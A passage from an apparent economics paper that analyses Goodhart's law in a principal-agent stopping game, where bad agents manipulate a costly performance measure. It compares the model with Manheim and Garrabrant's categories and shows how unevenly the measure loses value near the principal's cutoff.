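Within the adversarial type, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric they know someone will use from agents who respond to a reward attached to it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The stopping game is closer to the first case, although the threat of dismissal also attaches a reward to the performance measure. The colonial authorities wanted people to respond to the reward by hunting cobras, whereas the principal wants no response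 and only wants to learn what kind of agent she has.

Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models fit the stopping game poorly in two other respects. They contain no cost of manipulation, so they can't predict how much an agent will manipulate. In the stopping game, that cost determines whether he manipulates at all, when he starts and when he gives up. Their decision maker also selects whatever scores above a fixed level on the metric, whereas the principal sets her cutoff on a belief and changes how she interprets the metric as the agent's incentives change. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

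### Where the law is too strong

In the stopping game, a measure can keep its value even when the principal bases her decisions on it, contrary to what Strathern's version would lead us to expect. The measure loses no value if the agent is too impatient to mimic, and a very precise measure still reveals his type if the principal's chances to stop are rare enough.

The measure remains useful even when bad agents manipulate it heavily. Ekmekci and colleagues show that at every finite level of precision, the principal earns strictly more than she would with no information. This result requires only that manipulation is costly to the agent, though the gain may be tiny if the cost is very small.

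The measure loses all its decision value only in the limiting cases described earlier. Si and Zhou also invoke Goodhart's law for their pitfall of precision, where the measure loses only part of that value.

The word "collapse" fits the naive principal better than the principal in equilibrium. The naive principal estimated the gap between good and bad agents when nobody's funding depended on the figures, and she still uses that gap, μ, after bad agents have reduced it to 0.17μ at the cutoff. The principal in equilibrium uses the correct gap at every belief, so the relationship she relies on never breaks down, although it is weak when she most needs it.

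Goodhart's law also doesn't describe how unevenly a measure loses its value. In the running example, evidence accumulates as fast as it would with an honest measure while p is below 0.193. The speed falls to about 60 percent of that at p = 0.30, 13 percent at even odds, and 3 percent at the cutoff, where her decision is most sensitive to what she learns.

A principal who wants to know whether her measure still works should therefore test it on agents close to the cutoff, using evidence of their type that they couldn't influence, such as an audit of a few startups chosen at random from that group. If she tests it on all her agents together, it can seem to work even if she learns almost nothing from it about the agents she is thinking of dropping, because good agents outperform bad ones by 0.78μ at p = 0.30 and most of her agents may be at beliefs like that.
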